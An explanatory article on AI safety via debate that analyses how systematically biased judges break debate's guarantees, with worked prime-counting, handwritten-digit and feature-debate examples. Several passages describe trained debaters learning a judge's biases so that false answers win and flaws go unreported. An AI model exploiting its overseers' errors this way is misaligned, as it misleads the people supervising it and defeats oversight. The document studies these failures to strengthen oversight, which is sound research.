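# How systematically biased judges affect the theoretical guarantees of AI debate

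## How AI debate works and what its guarantees assume about the judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue against each other, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model. Theorists have proved that the correct answer wins under optimal play, but their proofs assume the judge's verdicts are correct. The proofs therefore don't establish whether a model must still tell the truth to win when the judge is systematically biased.

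Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. People can give feedback on some tasks they can't do themselves. For example, a person who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still tell whether the robot did one. But some results are too hard even to judge, because their flaws may be too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out such a flaw. If its criticism is also flawed, the first model can point that out, and so on until the disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. Irving told Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that debate grew out of Christiano's earlier work on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

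*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this narrowing with a software example. One model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the first model responds by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the program. A question like this, at the end of a line of argument and small enough for the judge to answer directly, is called a *leaf*.

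### The debate game

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same, so the rules force nobody to lie.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing.

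Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge would choose it if the debate stopped there. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It never covers beaches, Hawaii or many other relevant considerations. Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer. A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that two strong opponents will choose the path that matters most to the decision.

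After training, the system can answer questions without a debate or a judge. The judge influences the model during training, through the rewards.

### Optimal play

Step 5 makes debate a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the judge is accurate and each debater chooses only between the true answer and a false one. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. If the two answers are equally good, each debater has an even chance of winning, so the expected payoff is 0. Alice's payoffs are then as follows, and Bob's are the negatives of hers.

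| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives the true answer** | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice gives a false answer** | −1 | 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth. If both lie, either could win by switching to the truth, and if only one lies, that debater would do better by telling the truth. The *value of the game* is the first player's expected payoff at equilibrium, which is 0 here. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all give the first player the same expected payoff.

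The same definitions apply to real debaters, who choose among vast numbers of possible speeches. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal game for prover-estimator debate, a verification procedure computes a number between −1 and 1 from the exchange. One debater receives that number and the other receives its negative. The rules succeed if, in every equilibrium, the debater who answers first is right on almost all questions. To get near an equilibrium in practice, Irving and colleagues suggest self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and improves as its opponent does. Programs became strong at Go this way, but Irving and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would converge to optimal play.

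### Completeness, soundness and two kinds of error

Most of the theorems concern a version of the game in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The rules should satisfy *completeness*, meaning that Alice can win against any opponent if the claim is true, and *soundness*, meaning that Bob can beat Alice if it is false. Both properties are needed, because a judge who accepted every claim would satisfy completeness and one who rejected every claim would satisfy soundness.

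*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states the guarantee using two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice must obtain the verdict "true" with probability at least c, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If the claim is false, an honest Bob must keep the probability of that verdict at or below s, even against an Alice with unlimited computing power. When nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict moves c towards 1 and s towards 0.

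Repetition of this sort removes *random error*, which varies independently from one judgment to the next. If a judge misreads one question in five through inattention, the majority of three independent readings is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of eleven only about 1%. *Systematic error*, or bias, recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question or argument, so repetition doesn't remove it. A judge who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will give the same wrong answer all eleven times, and so will every member of a panel who shares the belief.

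Theorists represent the judge as a *human-judgment oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to each question. In the 2023 model, the oracle's answers may be random, but each is drawn independently, which is why repeating a question helps. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a procedure can overcome noise in the oracle by sampling it more often, but has to find different questions to ask if the oracle is systematically wrong about one.

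Training an artificial judge on human verdicts does not remove the systematic biases in those verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggest such a judge because human time is expensive, but they observe that a model fitted to human answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors.

### The PSPACE theorem

To find out how much a limited judge could supervise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm called H. It takes the question and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". It must run in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

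With no debate at all, H can answer only the questions that are easy for H. Now let Alice make one statement, x. She can win if there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1, where q is the question. This already covers puzzles whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check, such as whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Then let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice now needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for *every* y, in other words an argument that survives any objection. Further rounds extend the pattern:

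there is x₀ such that for all x₁ there is x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Each "there is" in the formula marks a turn for Alice, who needs one good move, and each "for all" marks a turn for Bob, whose every move Alice must be able to answer. The formula describes a tree with the question at the root. Each branch is a possible statement, and each path ends in a complete debate, to which H assigns 1 if Alice wins or 0 if Bob wins. Working backwards from the ends shows who wins under optimal play. A position is worth 1 on Alice's turn if at least one branch leads to a position worth 1, and on Bob's turn only if all branches do.

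Suppose Alice can open with statement *a* or statement *b*, and Bob can reply with *c* or *d*. H returns 1 for the debates *a–c*, *b–c* and *b–d*, and 0 for *a–d*. Alice loses if she opens with *a*, because Bob can reply with *d*. She wins if she opens with *b*, whichever reply Bob chooses, so the formula is true. If H also returned 0 for *b–d*, Bob could win against either opening, and the formula would be false.

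Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of *memory* that is polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. The proof uses the standard result that any such problem can be translated into a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and one of them wants the formula to come out true. H only has to evaluate the formula with the chosen values. The mathematics is much older than its application to AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful debaters before a polynomial-time judge to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

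PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, predicting a physical process over exponentially many steps if its state has a small description throughout, and counting exponentially many objects when each one is easy to check. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many of these problems are far beyond what any polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone. Under these rules, debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could explore the whole tree of possible debates one path at a time and reuse its memory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time judges as equal in power to PSPACE.

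Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and they did not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They think the theorem supports the idea that the models' capacity, rather than the judge's weakness, could be what limits debate.

### Counting primes before an accurate judge

Debate can let a weak judge settle a question that would take far too long to work out directly. The paper's best illustration is a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some large limit. Testing whether a single number is prime takes polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers below 2ⁿ, and even the fastest counting method the paper cites takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

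Alice claims a total number of primes in a range, then says how many lie in each half. The judge checks that her two figures add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong too. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality.

Take the numbers from 0 to 15. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. One way the debate can run is this:

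| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's figures for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but at every split at least one half would still have had a false count. A Bob who knows the true counts could have kept disputing a false half until he reached a single number that Alice was wrong about. This gives soundness. For completeness, suppose Alice had claimed six and given true counts throughout. She would then have been right about the final number, whichever halves Bob disputed.

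The work that debate saves grows quickly with the range. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits there are about 10³⁰ candidates, but the debate needs only 100 splits, some addition and one primality test. The same halving works for a long deterministic simulation. Alice states the result and the simulation's state at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until the dispute is about a single step.

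The judge's role can be even smaller. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a computation written as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed output and its two inputs, which total about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. This takes very little of the judge's time, but it also makes the verdict on the whole computation depend on one small check.

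### Where the guarantees rely on the judge

In the prime-counting debate, the judge correctly checks whether 15 is prime. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a human judge will be correct. The case for debate relies on a good judge in both the theorems and the informal argument that accompanies them.

In the theorems, the judge's answers count as true by definition. The PSPACE result starts with a problem and then picks a judge H to suit it, so it does not show that debate before whatever judge is available leads to the truth. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that the correct answer depends on the judge. In its version, any judging rule that yields a definite answer to every question under optimal play determines exactly one correct function.

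Later protocols replace H with the human-judgment oracle and keep the stipulation that human judgments define what is correct. The paper on prover-estimator debate refers to the "ground-truth oracle". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that formal analyses of debate make this stipulation, whereas its own model lets the person make mistakes. The stipulation is sensible for some tasks, such as the contract-drafting example in the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, because what a contract means ultimately depends on how people read it. But whether 15 is prime doesn't depend on human judgment, and under these theorems a judge who always called 15 prime would still be correct.

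The informal argument rests on a different assumption, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim: in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium. No theorem establishes the claim for human judges. They describe whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and they acknowledge that their theory treats judges as limited but free of error. They also suppose that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate, and they leave open whether people are above it. The PSPACE theorem cannot be used to locate any such threshold, because it assumes that judges never err. Locating it requires experiments with real judges, such as the one in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues,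 2026), which tested whether truth keeps its advantage when a debater exploits the judge's biases.

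## What a debate decides when the judge is biased

The PSPACE theorem still holds when the judge is biased, but optimal play then leads to whichever answer the judge's rule supports, even if that answer is false.

### The theorem with a biased judge

H′ denotes the actual judge, including their mistakes. Those mistakes may come from a false belief or from being too easily persuaded by a certain kind of argument. This section assumes only that H′ always gives the same verdict on the same debate.

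Replacing the judge H with a biased judge H′ in the formula for optimal play defines a problem made up of the questions for which the formula is true. Optimal play decides this problem correctly. The proof is the same as for H, because no step depends on whether the judge's verdicts are right.

In the small tree described earlier, Alice wins by opening with *b*, because H returns 1 whether Bob replies with *c* or *d*. If H′ wrongly returns 0 for *b–d*, Bob can win against either opening, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. If H′ errs on *a–c* instead, Alice still wins by opening with *b*. A bias changes the outcome only if it affects a verdict that optimal play depends on.

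A debate still has an equilibrium when the judge is biased. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium and a single value, provided the players can randomise. His theorem holds whatever the payoffs measure, so when they come from H′, the equilibrium rewards agreement with H′.

The same is true of later protocols. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the problem as the set of inputs on which a computation returns 1 when the human-judgment oracle answers its queries. Changing the oracle therefore changes the problem, and completeness and soundness hold for the new problem. Li and colleagues compute the value of an argument from the bottom up. Each leaf takes the oracle's answer, and a fixed rule computes each higher claim's value from those of its sub-claims, so wrong answers are carried up the tree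 in the same way as right ones.

When the judge is biased, the "honest" strategy can require a debater to argue for something false. The debaters in the 2023 model can consult the oracle too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in training they do this by predicting what a person would answer. If people wrongly believe that some number is prime, a debater who follows the "honest" strategy will argue that it is prime.

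### Counting primes before a judge who errs on three numbers

Suppose a judge uses a shortcut to decide which numbers from 1 to 100 are prime. The judge rejects 1 and all multiples of 2, 3 and 5 except 2, 3 and 5 themselves, and calls every other number prime. This gives the right answer for 97 of the 100 numbers, but the judge always mistakes 49 (7 × 7), 77 (7 × 11) and 91 (7 × 13) for primes. The judge therefore counts 28 primes instead of 25.

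Suppose Alice says 25 and gives true counts throughout. Bob knows the judge's rule, and at each split he disputes a half where Alice's count is lower than the count the rule gives. When a range has an odd number of members, the first half gets the extra one.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count (true) | Count under the judge's rule | Alice's figures for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
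| 1–100 | 25 | 28 | 15 and 10 | 1–50 |
| 1–50 | 15 | 16 | 9 and 6 | 26–50 |
| 26–50 | 6 | 7 | 3 and 3 | 39–50 |
| 39–50 | 3 | 4 | 2 and 1 | 45–50 |
| 45–50 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 0 | 48–50 |
| 48–50 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 49 |

Alice ends up claiming that 49 isn't prime. The judge tries 2, 3 and 5, finds that none divides 49, and gives the win to Bob. Alice couldn't have avoided this by dividing her total differently between the halves. Her total is three below the judge's, so at every split at least one half must also be below the judge's count, and Bob can keep choosing such a half until only one number is left.

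If Alice answers 28, counting 49, 77 and 91 as primes, she wins whatever Bob does, because she agrees with the judge about every number he could lead her to. Bob may know that 49 is 7 × 7, but these rules only let him choose a half. Liu and colleagues point out that even in a freer debate, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

The same bias reverses some yes-or-no answers. Suppose Alice defends the true claim that the number of primes up to 100 is odd. She has to support it with an odd total, but the only total she can successfully defend before this judge is 28, so she loses. If she defends the false claim that the number is even, she says 28 and wins. Completeness fails for the true claim and soundness fails for the false one. Nothing in this debate is random, so repeating it gives the same result.

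Debates about other questions can still reach the correct answer. A debate about whether there are more than 20 primes does, because the judge's count and the true count are both above 20. A debate about the number of primes up to 48 does too, because the judge makes no mistakes in that range.

### Chosen answers and assigned answers

The damage looks different to an outside observer depending on whether the debaters choose their own answers. Suppose first that they do. Each debater states a total and then gives counts for both halves of every range. The debate follows a half on which their counts differ, until they disagree about a single number. A debater who agrees with the judge about every number can't lose this debate. If each debater chooses between the true answer and the judge's answer, Alice's payoffs are as follows.

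| | Bob answers 25 | Bob answers 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers 25** | 0 | −1 |
| **Alice answers 28** | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both debaters to answer 28. The value of the game is 0, as it is with an accurate judge. In both cases the debaters agree with each other and win equally often, so an observer cannot tell from disagreement or win rates that 28 is wrong.

Irving and colleagues regard letting both players choose the same answer as an advantage, because then neither player has to fool the judge. But when the judge is biased, it also means that neither player has a reason to correct the judge's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest trusting the first model's output after training as long as the second doesn't point out a flaw, but a second model that learned to win with this judge would have no reason to object to 28.

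Now suppose that one debater is assigned to defend 25 and the other 28. The debaters disagree openly, but the judge sides with the false answer. An experimenter who already knows the right answer can detect the bias by counting how often the honest debater loses. On a question that nobody can check, those losses look just like the losses of a debater defending a wrong answer.

In their 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty must be the best strategy. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. The liar had to name a false digit in advance. The debaters chose their pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge,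 so they played close to optimally against that particular judge.

Debate with strong players removed many of the judge's errors. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any one of the nine possible lies succeeded. The remaining errors were concentrated where this judge was easiest to mislead. Its mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely, while the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

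### Whether the full computation is safe

In the prime-counting example, the debate worked as designed. It used a single question to reach the same count as asking this judge about all 100 numbers and adding up the answers, but that count was wrong.

Irving makes this distinction in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published in May 2025. He describes debate as a substitute for running a large computation, M, that can query a human, H. Running M in full would take far too long, so the debaters skip most of it. Typically M is a tree with the human's answers at its leaves. Its design includes whether the debaters may make counterarguments, when M queries the human and how the judges are trained. Irving's condition for safety is that M(H), the result of running M in full with H, is safe. His H is the human with all their errors, so it corresponds to H′ here. If M queries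 the judge about each number from 1 to 100, the result is M(H) = 25 with an accurate judge and M(H′) = 28 with the judge who uses the shortcut.

This is partly a point in debate's favour. A judge who checked all 100 numbers alone, using the same shortcut, would also arrive at 28, so debate saved them 99 checks without adding any error. But debate can't be expected to do better than M, and the safety of M(H) is an assumption about people that the complexity theorems don't prove.

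The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the same idea in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, M generates every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges rule on every path through the tree. The safety case requires the trained system to give the same outputs as a slightly altered version of M, since training never reaches an exact equilibrium. It also requires that, for most tasks, every slightly altered version of M gives a true output. UK AISI compares the system with M because people can't check the system's outputs against the truth directly.

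Because models simulate the judges in this M, bias can come from people's systematic errors about the world or from the model's systematic errors about what people would say. UK AISI suggests measuring the human errors through trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. It acknowledges that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers, and that researchers don't yet know how much systematic error is acceptable. It expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

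Irving divided the problem along the same lines in the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). In that protocol, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is. The judge checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other and, at the end, whether his estimate for one remaining claim is right. In the same comments, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Such a judge might give 80% to each of two positive-sounding claims that contradict each other. To keep his estimates consistent, Bob has to disagree with the judge about at least one of these claims, and Alice can pick that one.

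Irving replied that safety depends on whether every slightly altered version of the full computation is safe, and on whether training for debate produces one of those versions. He wrote that systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe before the question about training arises. He called this a big issue and gave the example of automated safety research. Many organisations plan to supervise that research with methods like debate, and people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

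Training the debaters better can't repair an unsafe M, and may make the outcome worse. Suppose Alice truthfully says 25 and Bob, knowing nothing about the judge, picks a half at random at every split. He lands on 49, 77 or 91 in only one debate out of 32, so Alice nearly always wins. Once Bob has learned the judge's rule through training, he wins every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides on doubly-efficient debate list this danger as future work, noting that debaters may take advantage of questions judges systematically get wrong.

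### Asking questions the judge gets right

Defenders of debate can reply that people design M, and that a better M can avoid the judge's mistakes. The prime-counting debate, for example, needs only one extra rule. When it reaches a single number above 1, whoever says the number isn't prime must name a smaller number, other than 1, that divides it, and the judge checks only that division. The judge still rules directly on 1, which they know isn't prime.

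If Bob now leads a truthful Alice to 49, she names 7 as a divisor. The judge divides 49 by 7, finds no remainder and gives her the win. If Alice answers 28 instead, Bob can lead her to a number she wrongly counts as prime and name a divisor himself. The winning answer is 25 again, although the judge still believes that 49 is prime, because M no longer depends on that belief. This M would take much longer to run in full. Checking every possible divisor of every number from 2 to 100 takes 4,851 divisions, but the debate needs at most one of them.

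A similar repair might work in the digit experiment. Irving and colleagues think the false 8s and 9s probably succeeded because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting. If debaters could also reveal blank pixels, an honest debater could disprove an 8 by revealing one where an 8 would have a stroke. They didn't test this change, but it would give the honest side better evidence without changing the judge.

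Designers can also have M get some answers from search results, sensors or other software instead of people, since the oracle in the 2023 model covers these sources too. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Another option is to look for computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers, a property that *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines formally.

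Another option is to use debate only where people judge well. UK AISI limits its safety case to questions about AI research and leaves out value judgments, because it expects less moral and emotional bias on research questions. It accepts that ordinary reasoning errors would remain. Irving's example of optimism about safety schemes is a reason for caution, because it concerns this kind of research.

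All of these repairs depend on knowing something about the judge. The divisor rule works because the judge divides correctly, which someone had to know or have good reason to assume. Irving proposes a different protocol for cases where nobody knows where the judge makes mistakes. It assumes a limit on how common those mistakes are.

The judge must also accept that the new questions are a fair way to settle the old one. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that the answers to the sub-claims determine the answer to the main claim. For example, M could ask the judge who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon three questions: how wide the wall is, how far away the Moon is, and how small an object the eye can make out at a given distance. M could then calculate the answer to the original question. The judge might get all three right and still reject the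 calculation because its conclusion seems obviously false.

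## Biases that favour one answer

A judge who rejects a sound calculation because its conclusion seems false has an *answer-favouring bias*. Such a bias helps whoever defends a particular answer, unlike a tendency to trust jargon, which either debater can exploit. The true answer can still win if the arguments for it are strong enough to outweigh the bias.

### A debate about independent facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which this comparison is exact. They treat the world as a list of facts, or features, such as the pixels of an image. In a *feature debate*, both debaters know all the facts and the judge knows none of them. Each debater first states an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed N. The judge can check any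 fact, so lying about one wouldn't help a debater, and the model leaves such lies out. The further a debater's answer is from the judge's final belief, the more that debater loses and the more the opponent gains.

This judge updates correctly on each fact but treats the facts as if nobody had selected them, although the debaters each pick the ones that help their case.

The model is simplest when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as different people's answers to a survey. Probabilities are then easiest to handle as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of a claim's odds, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. The strength of an argument is the natural logarithm of another ratio, the probability of the revealed fact if the claim is true divided by its probability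 if the claim is false. For example, a fact that is about 7.4 times likelier if the claim is true gives an argument of strength 2.

On this scale, independent arguments simply add up:

judge's final log-odds = starting log-odds + strength of the arguments for − strength of the arguments against.

The order of the arguments doesn't affect the sum, so each debater does best by using their N strongest. Kovařík and Carey prove that the only equilibrium is then for both debaters to state the probability that the judge will hold after hearing the N strongest arguments on each side.

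Suppose the claim is true, the judge starts at 50%, and each debater has three turns. The arguments for the claim have strengths 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 in log-odds, which add up to 4.5. Those against it have strengths 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 3.0. The difference is 1.5, so the judge ends up 82% confident that the claim is true.

### Adding a fixed bias

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong probabilities, but leave the analysis to future work. Suppose the evidence is independent and the judge weighs every fact correctly, but the bias lowers the judge's starting log-odds for the true claim by b. The judge adds the weight of each fact to the starting log-odds, so the final log-odds are also lower by exactly b.

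With a bias of 2, the judge in the example starts at 12% instead of 50% and ends at 38% (log-odds of −0.5). If the debaters choose their own answers, both will now say 38%. If one has to answer 1 ("certainly true") and the other 0 ("certainly false"), the payoff to the debater defending the truth falls from 0.64 to −0.24.

When an unbiased judge would start at 50%, the condition for honesty to win is therefore

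strength of the N best arguments for the truth − strength of the N best arguments against it > b.

The left-hand side is the evidence gap, which is how much bias a particular debate can tolerate. In the example, it is 1.5. Kovařík and Carey propose a similar test for debates in general, asking how far the scoring can depart from the ideal before the winner changes.

### When more rounds help

The evidence gap depends on the number of rounds, so adding rounds can sometimes overcome a judge's bias. In the example, each round brings the biased judge closer to the truth.

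| Round | Argument for the truth | Argument against | Evidence gap so far | Unbiased judge | Judge with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 38% |

Whether a fourth round helps depends on each side's next-best argument. If the honest debater's has strength 0.8 and the opponent's has strength 0.1, the gap grows to 2.2, and the biased judge's belief in the correct answer rises to 55%, enough for the right verdict. If both arguments have strength 0.3, the judge's belief stays at 38%. If the honest debater's has strength 0.1 and the opponent's 0.4, the extra round lowers the judge's belief to 31%. This can happen when a few strong arguments support the truth and many weak ones oppose it.

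Because the debaters use their strongest arguments first, a debater's later arguments can be no stronger than their latest one. In the example, the honest debater's third argument had a strength of 1.0, so each later one can add at most 1.0. A bias of 5 would leave the judge at −3.5 after three rounds, and the honest debater would need at least four more rounds to win, even if the opponent made no more arguments.

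If there is unlimited evidence for the truth but only limited evidence against it, a long enough debate overcomes any fixed bias. If both are limited, the gap between them eventually stops changing, and no amount of debate will overcome a bias larger than that final gap. Even after hearing all the evidence, a biased judge is still wrong by b, whereas an unbiased judge reaches the probability that the evidence justifies.

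More rounds help much more when the facts can settle the question. Kovařík and Carey show that if the answer depends on no more than N facts, debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. A wrong starting belief then does no harm, provided it gave the truth some chance, because the revealed facts leave nothing to guess. This result requires the judge to read the decisive facts correctly, so it doesn't cover the prime-counting debate from the previous section, where the judge got the decisive fact wrong.

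### When one answer is harder to argue for

Even a judge with no bias can favour one answer if the other takes more arguments to establish. Kovařík and Carey call such cases "unfair questions". Their example is a claim that is true only if all K separate conditions hold.

Suppose Alice correctly claims that all ten modules of a program work. The judge starts out thinking that each module has an independent 50% chance of working. In three turns, Alice can show that three modules work, but seven remain unproven, so the judge still gives her claim only a 1 in 128 chance of being true. Bob doesn't need any evidence against the claim, because he can use his turns on irrelevant facts until Alice runs out of time.

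If the judge's starting belief is accurate, this failure is rare, because all ten modules work in only 1 in 1,024 programs. Kovařík and Carey warn that such failures might become normal with a biased judge. Suppose 99% of modules actually work. All ten then work in about 90% of programs, but a judge who still assumes 50% gives the claim less than a 1% chance after seeing three working modules. A judge who knew the real rate would give it 93%.

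Different rules could remove much of this unfairness. If Alice could claim that all ten modules work and Bob had to name one that doesn't, a single check would be enough. Feature debate doesn't allow broad claims like Alice's, which Kovařík and Carey regard as a serious limitation. They think that letting debaters make such claims, and requiring them to stay consistent with them, is probably critical to debate's success.

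The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had a similar imbalance, because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting. This rule probably made the false claims of 8 and 9 described in the previous section easier to defend. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, and the main difference is that the 5 has gaps where the 8 closes its loops. Almost any pixel from a 5 therefore fits an 8 as well, and the honest debater couldn't point to the gaps. A 4 with an open top differs from a 9 in a similar way. In the terms of feature debate, the rule took away the honest debater's strongest arguments for these digits.

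The judge couldn't correct for the liar's choice of the most misleading pixels, because Irving and colleagues had trained it on randomly chosen pixels of the handwritten digits. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%, and using six reduced the honest debater's losses from 14.8% of images to 11.1%. Making the liar commit to one false digit helped much more. The honest debater won 88.9% of six-pixel debates under this rule, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

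### Belief bias

So far, the biased judge has started out favouring one answer but weighed each argument correctly. People often misjudge the arguments as well. *Belief bias* is the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs, rather than by its logic. For example, many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since cats also need water and aren't flowers.

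Belief bias is the first reason to worry about debate that Irving and colleagues discuss. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A debate follows only one line of argument, and the debaters have no reason to dispute a premise they both accept, so the judge may never hear the case for it.

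More rounds are less effective against this kind of bias. Suppose the judge from the earlier example starts at 50% but gives arguments for the unwelcome truth only half their proper weight. The judge's log-odds fall to −0.5 after the first round and −0.75 after the second, then stay at −0.75 after the third, which is a 32% belief in the truth. An unbiased judge would have become more confident in the truth with each round. The honest debater wins this debate after three rounds only if the judge gives arguments for the truth more than two thirds of their proper weight.

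Irving and colleagues suggest five remedies:

- take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges;
- find out who judges well and give those people more weight;
- improve the conditions or the instructions;
- learn which questions people can't judge reliably;
- train the judges, or let them improve with practice.

A majority vote helps only if most possible judges would get the question right. If 30% of them would side with the false answer, a panel of eleven chosen at random is wrong about 8% of the time. If 60% would, the panel is wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than relying on one judge. Irving and colleagues also suggest using the majority vote to identify the better judges, but when most judges share a bias, doing so would give less weight to those who are right.

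Their other way of finding good judges, using independent tests, avoids this problem. They cite Stanovich and West, who could partly predict belief bias from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. They also cite a study by Torrens that linked a lack of belief bias to skill at thinking of alternative versions of an argument's premises. These are correlations, so a judge who does well on such tests may still be biased on a particular question.

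The evidence on how conditions and instructions affect bias is mixed. Kahan found that people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask what is known rather than what they believe. Two of the studies that Irving and colleagues cite found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not. One study unexpectedly found that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.

The debaters would also learn to influence the judge's belief bias. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to do harm otherwise. They propose testing this on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, by measuring how the bias changes as the debate goes from one step to two or three.

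Feature debate also gives a reason to doubt that a single threshold of judging ability, of the kind Irving and colleagues suppose, would be enough for every question. A judge with a bias of 2 gets the right answer when the evidence gap is 3 but the wrong one when it is 1.5, so the same judge can be good enough for one debate and not for another, even if the bias is the same in both.

### Correcting a known bias

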